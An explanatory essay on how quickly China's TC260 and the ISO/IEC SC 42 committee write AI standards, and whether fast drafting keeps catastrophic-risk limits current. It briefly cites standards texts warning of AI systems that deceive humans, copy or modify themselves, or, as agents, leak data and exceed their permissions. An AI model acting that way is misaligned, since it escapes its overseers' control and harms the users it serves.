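# How Fast China and ISO/IEC Write AI Standards, and Whether Speed Keeps Catastrophic-Risk Limits Current

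## The two standards bodies and what they publish

AI standards are technical documents on how organisations should build, test, describe or manage AI systems. Most are voluntary, although a regulator or a large customer can make compliance a condition of doing business. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts AI security standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and countries vote in it.

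In October 2023 both committees were working on generative AI. TC260 held a public consultation on its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) from 11 to 25 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The finished version came out on 29 February 2024. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) dates the start of drafting to June 2023, so the document took eight or nine months. SC 42 had a smaller project, an amendment to add generative AI terms to its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) gave it 36 months, with publication due on 26 October 2026, which implies a start date of 26 October 2023.

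This contrast somewhat overstates TC260's speed, because the document it published quickly was not a national standard. The national-standard version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), did not follow until April 2025.

Drafting standards quickly helps with the worst risks from AI only if the standards contain limits on catastrophic risk and someone revises those limits as AI systems gain new capabilities. It may also mean that drafts get less scrutiny.

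### Who runs TC260

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that approves and numbers national standards. The committee dates from 2002, according to UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database*, and covers cryptography, data security and personal information as well as AI. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards and had over 80 in progress. SESEC, a project partly funded by the European Commission and European standards bodies, follows Chinese standards work from the inside.

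The committee answers to CAC, SAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to SESEC (2024). CAC's influence looks the strongest. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy head of CAC, and he still held both posts in March 2026 (SESEC, *Agenda of TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026). CAC also proposes projects to the committee, including a mandatory standard on AI agents in 2026, with China Mobile leading the drafting. MIIT is connected to the committee through the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), an institute under the ministry that serves as TC260's secretariat.

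Firms, universities and state institutes do the drafting for TC260. Only members of its working groups may take part, according to committee rules translated by SESEC. The preface to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities among the drafters. It also lists the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

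In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, Zhu (2024) calls this pattern "enterprise-led and state-guided" and disputes the common European assumption that the government commands and firms obey. The long list of companies supports Zhu's view. But Zhu also writes that private enterprises and academic institutes drafted all of China's national AI standards, and counts the 2024 requirements among them. Those requirements were not yet a national standard, and their drafters included a police research institute, which is neither a private enterprise nor an academic institute.

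In spring 2026 TC260 set up a separate working group for AI security, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Membership lets these firms take part in drafting, but the state has the final say on national standards.

### Who runs SC 42

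ISO and IEC created SC 42 under their joint committee on information technology, and no single government directs it. Its members are national bodies, the organisations that represent countries in ISO or IEC and cast their votes. SAC votes for China, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) votes for the United States. ANSI also provides the secretariat, according to ISO's page for the committee. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 since it began. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists working group convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

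Volunteer experts write the texts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) reports more than 800 experts, 32 published documents and 44 active projects. It gives the number of countries with full voting membership as 40 in one place and 45 in another. More than 70 outside committees and organisations, including the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, have liaison status, which lets them follow the work and comment on it but not vote.

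An objection from one country does not always stop a project. At the April 2024 plenary in Seoul, the United States objected to a second ballot on a proposed specification for lightweight AI systems, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 asked for the ballot anyway. Most of the other resolutions there passed unanimously.

SC 42 has a far wider mandate than TC260 has in AI. It is responsible for standards across the whole field and for guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI applications. Its projects include data quality, sustainability and healthcare vocabulary. On security and privacy it works with another ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 27. Comparing TC260 with SC 42 therefore means comparing a specialist security committee headed by a regulator with a generalist international committee.

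### Where the two systems meet

China's mirror committee for SC 42 is a different committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, whose secretariat is also at CESI. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), over 100 Chinese experts take part in the international SC 42. They convene its working groups on data and on computational approaches, have led six of its published documents and are leading five more. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing.

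One of the five Chinese-led projects is ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud staff who contribute to it proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject to the mirror committee. They had borrowed the international draft's framework but planned to change so much of the technical content to suit Chinese conditions that the standard would not count as an adoption of the ISO/IEC text. Most of the Chinese experts at the meeting liked the idea, and many wanted China to publish its standard before the international one came out.

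SESEC reports that more than 30 foreign experts also attended TC260's September 2025 meetings in Kunming. They came from ISO/IEC's security and consumer-privacy subcommittees, not from SC 42.

### The documents and their legal force

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 document | TC260 itself | None of its own | TC260-003, the 2024 requirements for generative AI services |
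| GB/T | SAC | Recommended | GB/T 45654-2025, the national-standard version of TC260-003 |
| GB | The State Council, or an agency it authorises | Mandatory | The standard on labelling AI-generated content |
| International Standard | ISO and IEC | Voluntary, but may contain requirements that auditors can check | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| Technical Specification | ISO and IEC | Voluntary; for subjects not yet ready for an International Standard | ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of AI systems |
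| Technical Report | ISO and IEC | None; information only | ISO/IEC TR 24372, an overview of computational approaches |

The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, governs Chinese standards. It bars anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Violators face civil liability and, in serious cases, prosecution. The law only encourages the use of recommended standards, such as those labeled GB/T. However, firms must announce which standards they follow, and a firm is also liable if its product falls short of a standard it has announced.

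TC260 documents do not appear in the law's list of standards. Geopolitechs describes them as preparatory material for national standards, or as interim "quasi-standards" where no national standard exists. The national data standards committee (全国数据标准化技术委员会, 2025) describes its own technical documents similarly, as guides for fast-moving fields that may later be put forward as national standards if industry accepts them. The committee's rules do not govern TC260, but TC260-003 similarly became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025.

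Chinese committees also publish guidance under the label GB/Z, and experts at the mirror committee told SESEC that some of it may later become recommended or even mandatory standards. CAC has proposed going straight to a mandatory standard for AI agents, but some participants in the working group objected that the technology is immature and that nobody has yet settled what an "agent" is.

ISO and IEC cannot make their standards compulsory, because neither can make law. ISO (2026) describes an International Standard as the result of an agreement between its member bodies. Countries may then adopt it as a national standard. For example, IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the Singapore Standards. Adopting a standard this way does not require anyone to follow it.

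The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so the same TC260 document can appear in English with either word in its title, which causes confusion. A TC260 "security" standard may cover what a chatbot tells its users as well as protection against hackers.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

In July 2023 CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a regulation with legal force but few technical details. TC260-003 supplies those details. Under the Measures, providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people have to file with the regulator. TC260 writes that these providers should assess their services by the methods in TC260-003 and submit the report; SESEC (2024) describes this as mandatory. For the assessment, the provider checks samples of training data and model output against a list of 31 risks and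 tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse.

So services must pass a compulsory test based on a text that has no legal force of its own. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Standardization Administration of China gives the later national standard the same role, presenting it in the introduction as support for filing, testing and evaluation.

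In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about how hard the safety assessment is to pass. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned filing into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. If Sheehan is right, TC260-003 works almost like law for public chatbots. If Zhang is right, it still requires firms to produce an assessment, but a weak result may have few consequences.

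The industry's objections to TC260-003 suggest that the document had practical force, since firms don't usually put much effort into contesting advice they can ignore. It limited providers who build on another company's foundation model to models already on file with the regulator, which ruled out foreign open models such as Llama 3. Chinese companies and experts objected, and TC260 left the clause out of the draft national standard, according to Geopolitechs.

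SC 42's standards become binding when a legislature writes them into law, a route Zhu describes for standards in general, or when a buyer puts them in a contract. Either step may come years after publication, or never. SC 42 has no filing system to enforce its standards, while TC260's chairman is a deputy head of the agency that runs China's filing system.

### What counts as a catastrophic-risk limit

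A catastrophic-risk limit is a stated capability, behaviour or level of risk at which a developer must not build or release an AI system, or may do so only with specified safeguards. "Catastrophic" means harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. For example, a limit could bar a developer from releasing a model that, in a specified test, enables people without training to make a biological weapon. An inspector could run the test, and the result would settle whether the developer may release the model.

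ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, sets a management requirement. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks of its AI systems and decide how to treat them, judging those risks by criteria it sets itself. Two companies could examine the same dangerous model, follow the standard fully and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. The standard may well make both companies more careful, but it sets no risk limit that either must stay within.

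Two provisions of TC260-003 come close to setting a catastrophic-risk limit. Its general provisions require providers to "exercise caution" toward AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to the risk that someone uses generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. These provisions address catastrophic risk but set no level of capability at which anything has to stop. The rule on training data does set a limit, barring providers from training on a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy information", but it concerns content that China's internet rules prohibit or discourage, from subversion to vulgarity.

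A standard that requires each firm to set its own danger threshold and keep to it is harder to classify. Under the definition above, this requirement is still a management requirement, because the standard itself sets no threshold, however strict a firm's own threshold is.

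## The argument for standards drafted under state direction

Supporters of China's approach argue that a regulator can respond to a danger while it is still new, because it can set the task, name the drafters and fix the deadline. SAC did this in June 2026, when its notice on 29 mandatory standards projects ordered a standard on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The notice puts CAC in charge, assigns the work to TC260, names China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre as drafters, and allows 18 months.

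The state news agency Xinhua (2026) republished a newspaper article that argued for acting now. According to the article, companies are deploying agents faster than expected, and the danger has spread from what a model writes to what it does. An agent may leak data, exceed its permissions, misuse a tool or stray from what its user wanted. A mandatory standard would turn broad safety principles into requirements that laboratories can test and that regulators could use to decide which products may enter the market.

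Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, made a similar appeal at a security conference in 2026, according to *Economic Daily* (2026). Zhao wanted faster work on safety norms and certification for agents, with separate treatment for high-risk ones. At the same conference, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering compared current security work to putting out fires wherever they start, and said that defenders who work this way will always lag slightly behind a swarm of attacking agents. Wu proposed building defensive systems that anticipate attacks, not writing standards faster, but the same reasoning applies to standards, since rules written in response to last year's attacks will not help much if attackers adapt within days.

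Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives the most compact version of the case. In September 2026 TC260 released the third yearly version of its AI safety framework. On state television's *News 1+1* (2026), Wen described releasing three versions in three years as "small steps, fast pace" (小步快跑). Wen said the newest version concentrates on agents because models began to carry out tasks in late 2025, and the effects can now spill over from the virtual world into the physical one. On this view, a rule only has to fit the systems people are using now, because the next version can deal with whatever comes after.

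TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes the same idea a principle, called "agile governance" (敏捷治理). It calls for tracking the technology closely, grading risks, responding rapidly and adjusting constantly, so that governance "runs alongside" AI. The preface adds a reason especially relevant to catastrophic risk: AI shows signs of accelerating its own development, and the speed and direction of that development may escape human foresight and control. If so, a rule that takes three years to write could arrive several model generations too late.

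Safety is only one motive for writing standards quickly. The framework names AI innovation as the first priority and treats timely control of risk as a way to support it. The article republished by Xinhua also presents the agent standard as a bid for influence over international rules. A committee that hurries to be first may publish sooner without improving safety.

### From a regulation to a national standard

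The usual path has five steps, and TC260-003 went through all of them.

State-directed drafting starts with a regulation that creates a need for a standard. Here that regulation was the Interim Measures, whose Article 17 provides for the security assessment, as SESEC explains. Drafting began a month before the Measures came out. TC260 works under CAC's guidance, so its drafters probably knew what the regulation would require and didn't have to wait for the final version, which would have been harder for an outside committee.

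Chinese regulators don't always coordinate this well. Xi and Liu (2026) examined how China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and departmental rules refer to technical standards. Some provisions relied on standards that were missing or didn't fit, which left the provisions empty. Others cited a specific edition of a standard and weren't updated when it was revised, and some standards came out after the laws that needed them. State direction may therefore have worked better for generative AI than it typically does.

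Even if the state picks the organisation that leads a standard, TC260's participation rules don't let that organisation write it alone. The rules, in a translation by SESEC (2019), require it to call for participants within 30 days of taking on the standard. Research institutes, manufacturers, users and testing bodies from the working groups can join. The drafting group must meet at least every two months, and a participant that misses two meetings in a row loses its place.

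The third step makes the system quick because TC260 publishes the document on its own authority. According to its preface, TC260-003 was released by TC260 itself, with no approval or number from SAC. In October 2024 the committee also adopted rules for drafting and managing its practice guides, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Firms then use the text. They had a strong reason to use TC260-003, because providers of public chatbots needed an assessment for filing. The safety framework is not tied to any such procedure. Wen accepts that the framework is guidance and not law, but calls it a yardstick that regulators can measure a company against, and adds that following it may win a firm more trust from customers.

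Finally, the tested text becomes a national standard. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 justified this step for TC260-003 by citing "a good consensus among various regulators and companies" and wide use in industry. There had been little time to establish either, because TC260 put the draft national standard out for comment in May 2024, only twelve weeks after publishing TC260-003. The drafters had reported to a meeting that reviewed national standards projects in September 2023, before any draft of TC260-003 was public. The national standard was therefore under way from the start, before a trial could produce results.

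The trial lasted longer than twelve weeks. SAC published the national standard in April 2025 and it took effect that November, so firms had 14 months of practice before the final text and 20 before it applied. TC260's rules also require drafters to test, after the comment period, whether a standard is workable and to report the result. But consensus and wide use show that companies can follow a text, not that the services became safer, which matters more for a limit on dangerous capabilities.

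### The official time limits

China's rules for national standards permit a slower process than its reputation suggests. The *Measures for the Administration of National Standards* (2022), in force since March 2023, allow 18 months for a recommended standard and 24 for a mandatory one. These periods run from when SAC issues the project plan to when the drafters submit the text for approval, so SAC's final review takes additional time. Separate measures on mandatory standards take precedence where they differ.

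The national data standards committee's procedure is an example of a written fast track, though the full rules that TC260, its sister committee, uses for its own documents may well differ.

| | Data committee's technical document | GB/T | GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on the proposal | None | Usually at least 30 days | Usually at least 30 days |
| Time allowed for drafting | Usually one year | Usually 18 months | Usually 24 months |
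| Extension | None; the project lapses | Up to 6 months | Up to 12 months |
| Public comment on the draft | Usually 30 days | Usually at least 60 days | Usually at least 60 days, with notice to the World Trade Organization |
| Final approval | The committee's leadership | SAC | The State Council, or an agency it authorises |
| Review after publication | Yearly, once a document is over two years old | Usually within five years | Usually within five years |

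A mandatory standard can take 36 months to reach the approval stage if it gets the full extension. SC 42 also allowed 36 months for its generative AI vocabulary amendment, but that period included publication.

China's leadership has wanted to speed up standards drafting for years. The *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, set a target of reducing the average time to develop a national standard to less than 18 months by 2025. In March 2024 the market regulator's action plan for 2024–2025 (2024) repeated the figure but applied it only to newly approved projects, which excluded older ones that were already late. Zheng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), who study standardisation in China, still found far too few standards for generative AI technology and services at the end of 2025, and called for faster drafting. The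 state has since responded by developing many standards at once. Yicai (2026) reports that the market regulator, MIIT and others are running 146 national AI standards projects as a single programme.

Article 33 of the Measures lets drafters shorten the time limits for standards urgently needed in a sudden emergency. The 2024–2025 action plan also promised a mechanism for quickly releasing public-safety standards in a state of emergency, in a passage about gas, dangerous chemicals, fireworks and similar hazards. It is unclear from either text whether a new AI capability would count. SAC did not treat agents as an emergency. It gave them 18 months, the longest period given to any of the 29 projects in its June 2026 notice. Most of the other projects revise existing standards, which is easier, but those for heated tobacco (16 months) and electric wheelchairs (eight months) are also new.

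The Measures also let a department or committee propose an amendment sheet when only a few technical requirements need to change. Once SAC approves and announces the sheet, it has the same force as the standard. An amendment sheet could in principle update a capability threshold without a full redraft. The ordinary review interval of up to five years would be far too long to keep such a limit current.

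### Which steps save time

A TC260 document skips the opening steps of the national procedure, which are an application to SAC, an assessment of the project by SAC's reviewers, and a 30-day public comment period on whether the project should exist.

Comment periods on drafts are also shorter, sometimes much shorter. TC260 gave the public 14 days for TC260-003 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, 13 days for a guide on responding to generative AI security incidents. It issued its draft 2023 guide on labelling AI-generated content on 8 August and asked for comments by 11 August, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). All three periods were shorter than the data committee's 30 days.

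However, comment periods explain only a small part of the difference. The draft national standard based on TC260-003 was open for comment for 60 days, about six and a half weeks longer than the original. After consultation closed, TC260 took four months to finish the original, while the national version took nine months to go through revision, technical review and SAC's approval.

No other country votes on any of these texts. China must notify the World Trade Organization of mandatory standards, so foreign governments can object, but they cannot stop the project. Disputes inside China can also go to a higher authority of a kind that international committees lack. When a national standard causes a serious conflict between departments, SAC tries to settle it, and if it fails, the matter goes to a coordination body under the State Council.

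Opponents can block a text in China. Under the data committee's procedure, if the experts who review a document can't reach consensus, it needs the support of two thirds of those voting and fails if more than a quarter oppose it. In SC 42, one country's objection doesn't necessarily stop a project. China's speed advantage may come less from a lack of vetoes than from not having to spend time consulting dozens of countries and answering their comments.

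### Where the speed comes from

State direction, fewer participants and a lighter type of document could each explain the speed. TC260's own record points more towards the lighter document, although supporters usually credit state direction.

The best comparison is between TC260-003 and the national standard that grew out of it. They had the same subject, the same committee and the same regulator behind them, and work on both began in June 2023. TC260-003 took about eight months, while the national standard took 22, even though it could borrow most of its content from TC260-003. State direction can't explain the difference, because both had it. A smaller circle of drafters probably can't either, because companies, universities and state institutes worked on TC260-003 too. The two documents differed in type, and so in how much review and approval they went through.

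The agent standard fits this pattern. SAC's notice makes the state's direction explicit, and all three named drafters are state-owned or state-run. Yet if they use their full 18 months, they will submit a text in December 2027, and companies will then need a transition period before it applies. This is slow for agile governance. The quick response on agents in 2026 was a new version of the nonbinding framework.

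Lighter documents aren't always quick, though. TC260 closed the consultation on its incident-response guide on 31 December 2024 and adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. That took eight and a half months, nearly as long as the national standard took after its own consultation, even though the guide didn't need SAC's approval. TC260-003 may have moved faster because CAC needed it: the filing system for chatbots would have been hard to run without a method of assessment, whereas firms could handle security incidents for a while without the guide. If so, how quickly a document gets finished depends on how urgently the regulator needs it, but three or four documents are too few to be confident.

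State direction speeds up drafting less than its supporters claim. It lets drafters start before a regulation is final and probably gives urgent texts priority. Its main contribution is to give companies a reason to follow a document that has no legal force. A private association could also write a guide in eight months, but it couldn't make hundreds of chatbot providers assess themselves against it.

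### Bargaining with industry

The argument also depends on the regulator getting its way, which several scholars doubt. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2025), in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, describe China's model as state-guided but find that firms have gained a stronger position in recent years, in both innovation and standards. They criticise Western media and think tanks for exaggerating the power of the Chinese state. Their study covers China's AI standards policy as a whole and emphasises its ambitions abroad, so it is only indirect evidence of how CAC deals with companies over security rules. Angela Huyue Zhang's account of the filing system, in which many firms merely register their assessments, more directly suggests that the regulator's control is limited.

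TC260 dropped the clause against foreign foundation models from TC260-003 after industry objected, whereas a regulator that simply dictated terms would have kept it.

This somewhat weakens the image of a state that sees a danger and promptly forbids it, but it weakens the claim about speed less, since bargaining can take place after publication. TC260 can issue a text in months partly because it doesn't have to settle every dispute first. Firms that dislike a provision can fight it while the national standard is in preparation. Supporters could call this a strength because the public gets some protection early, the regulator learns which rules are unworkable, and the mistakes don't become permanent.

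The arrangement looks less reassuring for catastrophic-risk limits. The companies whose models come closest to a strict limit on dangerous capabilities have the most to lose from it. They also probably have the best technical knowledge of those capabilities, so the drafting group needs them. If they can negotiate a limit down once it starts to cost them money, a quick first version will protect the public only until the next draft. CAC has the authority to refuse, but it gave way to the companies when it faced a similar choice over the rule on foreign models.

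## The argument for slow drafting by international ballot

The case for SC 42's slower method starts from competition between developers. If one company holds back a dangerous model and a rival in another country releases a similar one, the first company loses money and the world is hardly any safer. Everyone who could cross a catastrophic-risk limit therefore needs to accept it. TC260 can issue a document within months, but its documents mainly affect companies that answer to Chinese regulators. In SC 42, the United States and China comment on the same draft, and the committee has to respond to both.

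A shared limit also needs shared terms. Two laboratories could both promise not to release a model that gives "meaningful help" with a biological weapon and mean very different things by it. Diab, SC 42's chair, describes this kind of problem in ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), an interview about the committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. Diab says that even technologists from different fields misunderstand each other. Thirty-five countries voted on the draft, and regulators, ethicists and people with legal backgrounds took part alongside engineers. Diab has an obvious interest in praising the committee, but the point about vocabulary is hard to dispute, because people in different countries can't compare test results until they agree on what the test measures.

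International agreement also carries some legal weight. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are generally supposed to base technical regulations on the relevant international standard. A WTO committee has defined six principles for deciding which standards count as international. ISO/IEC (2026) lists them in the 21st edition of the *Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns the needs of developing countries. A TC260 document would have trouble meeting them, however good its content, because other countries get no vote on it. A limit from SC 42 would have a better claim to become the basis for national laws. But a limit published after AI systems have already exceeded it is neither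 effective nor relevant, so the principles also give some support to faster drafting.

Slow drafting by many countries may also avoid mistakes that one government would make alone. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, accept that a government can break a deadlock by imposing a standard. They warn that the government may lack the expertise to choose well, may come under the influence of the industry it regulates, and may leave everyone stuck with its choice. TC260 brings companies into the drafting, which adds expertise but probably also increases the industry's influence.

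### One project from idea to publication

Suppose a national body wants SC 42 to write a standard that includes a test of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon and sets a score above which the developer may not release the model.

The national body could begin with a preliminary work item, an optional stage for subjects that aren't ready for a formal project. The committee can open one at a meeting or by correspondence. The item can stay open for up to 24 months while experts work out whether such a test is feasible. At this stage there is no ballot on a draft and no formal procedure for comments.

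The formal proposal goes to a 12-week ballot, which the chair can shorten to eight. Two thirds of the full members that vote must approve it. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts. A no vote counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat isn't allowed to judge whether the reason is good. In this case, a country might object that biological weapons are a matter for its health or defence ministry, not an AI committee.

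If the proposal passes, a working group writes the first full draft. The rules set no time limit for this stage and require no ballot, so it lasts until the experts agree. They would have to decide who takes the test, what help the comparison group gets, and how much improvement is too much. Widening the project's scope at this stage requires another two-thirds vote.

National bodies then receive the committee draft and have eight to 16 weeks to comment. ISO/IEC treats this as the main stage for settling technical disagreements. The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks, and the committee must respond to every one. If a country points out that publishing a test in full would show attackers what to study, the committee could leave out the questions and describe only how to construct them. A small group drafting in a hurry might miss the problem.

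The committee stage ends when the chair judges that there is consensus, rather than when a fixed majority votes in favor. The rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. If the chair doubts whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle it.

The enquiry ballot is the main vote. All national bodies, including those outside SC 42, have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A country can't make a yes vote conditional on changes; if it finds the draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and explain why. If 35 countries voted yes or no on the imagined limit, nine votes against would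 defeat it.

Within 12 weeks of the ballot, the secretariat reports the result, reproduces the comments and gives its response to each one. A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. If a draft passes but needs technical changes, the chair can send it to a final vote or hold a second enquiry ballot of eight weeks. A failed draft can go back for revision, become a less demanding type of document, or be dropped.

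The final vote lasts six weeks and uses the same two thresholds. Countries can still comment, but the text can no longer change, so the committee keeps their comments for the next review. ISO and IEC then have six weeks to publish.

The freeze could leave a catastrophic-risk limit out of date. ISO and IEC may take 12 weeks to circulate the final draft, so up to 24 weeks can pass between the last technical change and publication. If a new model showed during that time that the limit was far too high, countries couldn't correct it before publication. They could only vote the standard down, or publish it and start an amendment.

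### Where the time goes

The ballots themselves are fairly short.

| Step | Every step at its default length | Shortest permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal ballot | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Consultation on the committee draft | 8 weeks | Skipped |
| Enquiry ballot | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final ballot | 6 weeks | Skipped |
| Total | 38 weeks | 20 weeks |

The rules allow far more time than this. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has been on a committee's work programme for more than 36 months, or about 156 weeks, without reaching the final vote. That period starts once the proposal has passed. Consultation on the committee draft and the enquiry ballot together normally take 20 weeks. Administrative steps can take another 36: four to compile comments, 16 to finish the draft for enquiry, and 16 to prepare the final text afterwards. That leaves volunteers about 100 weeks to write the text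 and argue about it.

An older ISO planning chart shows a similar pattern. Its 36-month schedule allowed committees about 23 months to prepare a draft and about 13 for everything after that, including translation, the enquiry ballot, handling comments and publication. The 24-month schedule kept those 13 months and cut drafting to about 11. Skipping the final vote saved only about four weeks.

This weakens the link between slowness and international agreement. A committee that began with a finished draft could hold every vote and publish in under two years, even if each administrative step took the maximum time, provided no draft had to be circulated twice. China took about as long to turn TC260-003 into a national standard. Much of the delay in SC 42 therefore comes from writing the text and agreeing on it, not from the voting periods. Some of that time is valuable because experts may need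 it to find a test that works, but some is probably lost because the drafters are volunteers with other jobs.

### What the 2026 rules changed

The current rules took effect on 5 October 2026, replacing the previous *Directives* and three separate supplements, including one for JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. In a circular to its members, ISO (2026) describes the new time limit as stricter and simpler than the old ones. Projects used to follow one of several schedules, but now they all have 36 months to reach the final vote. An International Standard or an amendment to one can get a single extension of up to 12 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss the deadline.

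Under another new rule, ISO and IEC cancel preliminary items that don't reach the proposal stage within 24 months. Items that were already open have until April 2027. The chair can also shorten the proposal ballot without a formal committee resolution and skip the committee draft without a committee decision.

Skipping the committee draft saves at least eight weeks, but it removes the stage where countries can object before they have to vote. For a contested limit, that loss would outweigh the time saved. ISO/IEC advises against skipping the stage where doing so could damage consensus or quality.

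Under the new deadlines, a project that used its full preliminary period, its extension and the maximum time for the last steps could still take nearly seven years from first idea to publication. Projects without an extension have 36 months, and they must reach the enquiry stage by month 30. A project that only just meets that deadline has 26 weeks left for the enquiry ballot and the work on the final text, which can together take 28. It will probably need the extension if the ballot turns up serious objections.

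The reform mainly limits how long a project can drift. By December 2026 the rules had applied for only two months, so it was too soon to tell whether committees would finish sooner or lose more projects.

### Economic models of slow committees

Economists have studied slow standards committees since the 1980s, mostly for compatibility standards, which let different products work together. In the basic problem, two firms would both rather share a standard than use different ones, but each earns more if the shared standard is its own, so each has a reason to hold out.

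Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compare two ways that two firms can try to settle on a shared standard. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either makes a choice it can't reverse. In a market, they don't talk, and coordination depends on one firm committing first and the other following. The committee is slower but more likely to produce one, because in the market both firms may commit to incompatible designs at once. Farrell and Saloner find that the committee does better overall, even after allowing for the value of speed.

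The committee system works better still if either firm can break away and commit during negotiations. AI standards already work a little like this. SC 42 negotiates while China publishes its own texts, and many Chinese experts wanted their national standard on generative AI risks to come out before the international one. Chinese speed might therefore help SC 42 by giving other countries something to agree on. The comparison is loose because TC260 can revise its documents, while a firm in the model can't take back its commitment.

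This comparison counts only the value of speed to the firms. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe while they negotiate, each month of delay also exposes everyone else to that risk, and the committee's advantage could disappear.

In Farrell and Saloner's model, firms know everything relevant about each other, and an immediate coin toss between two equally matched firms beats a long negotiation. But a coin toss may pick the worse design. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012), Farrell and Simcoe therefore ask what happens when one proposal is better and only its sponsor knows how good it is.

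In their model, two sponsors fight a war of attrition, which ends when one gives in. They can't pay each other or compromise. The winner receives W times the quality of the winning proposal and the loser receives L times that quality, with W larger than L. Vested interest is the gap between W and L relative to L, or v = (W − L)/L. Both sponsors prefer either proposal to no standard, and neither earns anything until they agree.

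A sponsor with a weak proposal gives in early, because it has less to gain from winning. The better proposal therefore wins, but the wait is expensive. If the weaker proposal has quality q, the share of the standard's value that survives the delay is

(K(q) / μ)^v

Here μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as q. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the weaker proposal scores 0.8, K(q)/μ is 0.36. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, v is 1 and the sponsors lose 64% of the value by waiting. If the winner gets only 10% more, the sponsors lose about 10%. Delay is worst when both proposals are good and a lot of money depends on which one wins.

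A neutral party who knows nothing about the quality of the proposals can improve on this by letting the contest run for a while and then tossing a coin. In the same example, with v at 1, the best time to toss the coin is when delay has reduced the value by one ninth. The weakest proposals have dropped out by then, and anything learned by waiting longer would be worth less than the value lost to further delay. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government deadline or a neutral voter could serve this purpose in practice.

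The model leaves out two things that matter for catastrophic risk. The first is the welfare of people outside the committee. If the sponsors themselves feared a catastrophe, that fear would have the same effect as impatience, and they would give in sooner. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders wouldn't hurry them, so the best moment to intervene would come earlier than the model implies. The second is a participant who would rather have no standard. Some developers may well prefer to have no limit on releasing their AI models. Such a company has no reason ever to give in, so its patience isn't evidence of whether its arguments are good.

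Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) presents a more favorable view of delay. In its model, committee members keep improving their proposals, and the member with the best design can offer concessions to the others. The committee adopts a proposal only when everyone agrees. Some waiting is worthwhile because the technology improves. The committee waits too long only if members gain privately from having their own proposals adopted and concessions are an inefficient way to share those gains.

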